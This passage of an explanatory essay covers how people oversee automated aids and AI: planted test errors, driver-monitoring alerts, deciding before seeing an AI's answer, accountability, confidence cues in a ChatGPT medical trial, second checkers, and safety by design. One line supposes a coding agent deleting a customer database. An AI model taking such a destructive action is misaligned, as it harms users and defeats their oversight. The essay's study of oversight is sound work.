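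The measure also takes time to become reliable. About 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher minimum reliability for decisions about an individual, such as sending her for more training, and reaching it took 214 images on average. At 20 planted errors per 1,000 outputs, an operator would have to review more than 10,000 outputs to see that many.

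Errors planted in an AI's work can also do harm, so if an operator misses a false diagnosis that her hospital planted, the software has to remove it before it reaches the patient's record. She has to treat every error she finds as real until the software identifies it as a test, even though 20 out of 21 are tests in the example. Screeners may also wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that it planted nothing there.

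### Cameras and alerts

A camera can detect when an operator looks away for too long. In Victor's test-track experiment, reminders stopped the very long glances away, but many drivers still hit the obstacle. Cameras are probably better at preventing operators from looking away than at getting them to act on what they see.

An alert might not have prevented the crash in Tempe. Vasquez's last glance down began about six seconds before the impact. If an alarm had sounded after three seconds and she had looked up half a second later, she would have had between half a second and a second and a half to recognise Herzberg and brake in time. But she had looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the last three minutes. If a system had reported such glances to a supervisor, someone could have stopped the drive, or an earlier one, before Herzberg was in danger.

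An alarm that sounds sooner leaves more time to react, but it also goes off during harmless glances at a mirror or a speedometer. Drivers may then learn to silence it without paying attention, as some do by nudging the wheel.

Showing people which parts of an image they have already examined has had little benefit for visual search. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports six experiments that tested this kind of feedback. Only one showed a benefit, which disappeared when the researchers repeated that experiment almost exactly. Looking at every part of a scan does not ensure a good search, because a person can look at a tumour without recognising it.

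Being watched may by itself slightly reduce missed errors. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found more targets when a camera recorded them, although they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the computer's has to look at the evidence and cannot simply copy the computer's answer, although she may still change her mind when she sees it.

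In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ways of presenting an AI's suggestions to 199 people making decisions about nutrition. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than designs that simply showed the suggestion with an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least, so many staff would probably switch such a feature off if their employer let them.

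Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional judgment first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. If the AI is usually more accurate than the person, deciding first could cause more errors than it prevents.

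Deciding first also takes more time. Suppose a radiologist needs five minutes to read a scan herself and one minute to review an AI's reading. Deciding first on all of 1,000 scans would add 5,000 minutes, which removes most of the reason for having the AI. Deciding first on a random 100 would add only 500 minutes. This would directly protect only those 100 patients, but it would give her regular practice and let the hospital measure how often she and the AI disagree.

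A programmer cannot sensibly write all the code before she sees the agent's version, but she can decide in advance what correct code should do, for example that a $50 charge and a $50 refund must leave a balance of zero. Most of the programmers who missed silent defects had never devised a test that would expose them. Writing such tests before reading the code might help, because the code could not then influence what she chooses to test, but the experiment with coding agents did not include this.

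### Accountability

People may also check more carefully if they expect to have to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, using a flight simulation with an imperfect automated aid. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

This result is more encouraging than that of the 1998 experiment with airline pilots, in which making pilots more accountable had no significant effect. The results may differ because people were accountable for different things in the two experiments, or because the pilots probably felt responsible already. It is also hard to tell from an hour in a laboratory whether the effect would last through months of routine work in which nobody asks for an explanation.

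Employers should measure accuracy as well as speed. A hospital that asks doctors to justify slow work but never asks about the AI errors they accepted gives them a reason to check less. Employers could measure accuracy by planting errors and recording how many each person catches. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners based on such records, although a score from only 50 planted images would partly reflect luck.

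It is also unfair to hold people accountable for errors they had no time or means to catch.

### Showing how confident the machine is

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 90% of the time cannot tell which answers to check. A confidence rating for each answer could direct her attention to the doubtful ones.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids*, tested confidence ratings with 30 flight instructors in a simulator. An aid helped the instructors detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence, updated during the flight. Those who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

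The Lahore group that tested AI-trained physicians with flawed advice has since tried a similar measure. In a trial that Qazi and colleagues posted as a preprint in June 2026, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a numerical rating of the particular recommendation, with a traffic light. According to the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the light depended on the average:

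- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were completely confident.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, errors in half of the recommendations had lowered scores by 14 points. If errors lowered scores by a similar amount here, the cues recovered about half of the loss, though the true share could be far smaller or almost all of it. The physicians always saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show whether a plain statement of ChatGPT's accuracy would have worked as well without the traffic light.

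The cues are very easy to show, and the result is the best evidence so far that changing the screen can help trained physicians resist a language model's errors. But the traffic light is also an automated aid and can be wrong.

Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 errors, and a physician without cues catches 40 of them. With cues, she catches 70% of the errors marked red. She catches only 20% of the others, because the absence of a red light reassures her:

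| Errors marked red | Caught with a red light | Caught without one | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 49 | 6 | 55 |
| 40 | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| 20 | 14 | 16 | 30 |

In this invented example, the cue helps only if it marks more than 40% of the errors. Below that, the physician would do better without it. Red lights on correct advice would do further harm if they led her to reject the advice.

The Lahore researchers wrote the errors themselves, and other language models may detect these errors more easily than those ChatGPT makes unprompted. Models that learned from similar text may all rate the same false claim highly. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, had also produced the original advice. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had the same weakness when it compared two positions that came from the same compass and speed log. A hospital considering such a cue should first test it on errors the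 model has made in real work and count how many the cue marks red.

### Adding a second checker

If two people each catch 80% of errors independently, together they should catch 96%. In practice they usually catch fewer, because the errors one person misses tend to be hard for everybody to catch.

Suppose that of 100 errors, 70 are obvious and 30 are subtle. Each checker catches 95% of the obvious errors and 45% of the subtle ones, or 80 in all. Two such checkers would together catch about 91, rather than the 96 expected if each had an 80% chance of catching every error. If each relaxed because the other was also checking, and caught only 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, they would together catch about 85. That is five more than one checker working alone, for twice the staff cost.

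Experiments have had mixed results on how much a second person helps. Chen and Howe describe a study by Wolfe's group in which two searchers tended to miss the same rare targets, so the second added little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a simulated mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than people working alone. In Skitka's flight simulation, pairs did about as well as individuals.

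In breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. The third radiologist reduces false alarms but can also overrule the only reader who saw a cancer.

A second checker is probably more useful if their job differs from the first checker's. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a study in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type than when one person looked for all of them. Two people reviewing an AI's medical report could divide the work this way, with one checking the doses against the patient's chart and the other the diagnosis against the scan. They should record their findings before they talk, so that neither can rely on the other.

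The second checker can be a computer. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers with less work than two radiologists did under standard reading. This may have worked partly because computers and people miss different things. Two language models are less likely to differ in what they miss.

### Making safety depend less on watching

All these measures rely on someone to notice an error in time. In some jobs nobody can do that reliably, however well the employer arranges the work. A person who supervises four moving cars by video will usually be watching a different car when a pedestrian steps out in front of one. Such a job needs either cars that brake for pedestrians by themselves or one supervisor for each car.

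Redesign is also the better choice when the machine already has the information the operator needs, because a built-in safeguard can work wherever the operator is looking. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver flagged its positions as invalid, and an autopilot programmed to read the flag could have sounded an alarm within seconds. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, might well have prevented the crash in Tempe.

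A designer who cannot prevent an error may be able to make it reversible. When a coding agent deletes a customer database, its user has a few seconds to object. If the system keeps deleted data for a week, a user who reviews the agent's work once a day has seven chances to find the mistake. Storing the data for a week is usually a small burden compared with approving every command. This does not work for a drug that a patient has already taken, so someone has to check the drug before the patient takes it.

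Other errors become visible only when someone looks at many cases together. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In *real-time oversight*, a person corrects individual outputs. In *systemic oversight*, someone studies the system's performance over days or weeks and can have it redesigned or retrained. *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. An operator who corrects individual outputs may have neither the data nor the authority for the other two.

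Systemic oversight can detect changes in an aid's error rate that individual operators would miss. One person who makes 100 decisions can hardly tell whether the rate has risen from 10% to 15%. A hospital that combines the records of 40 such operators would expect 400 errors at the old rate and see about 600, far more than chance would explain. But it can count only the errors that somebody finds, so it also needs to recheck a random sample of the outputs that its staff accepted.

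Automatic safeguards can fail too, and people come to rely on them, as the Royal Majesty's officers relied on their position alarm. So someone has to test each safeguard against the failure it is supposed to catch. The ship's crew could have tested the alarm in harbour by unplugging the antenna and waiting to see whether the alarm sounded.
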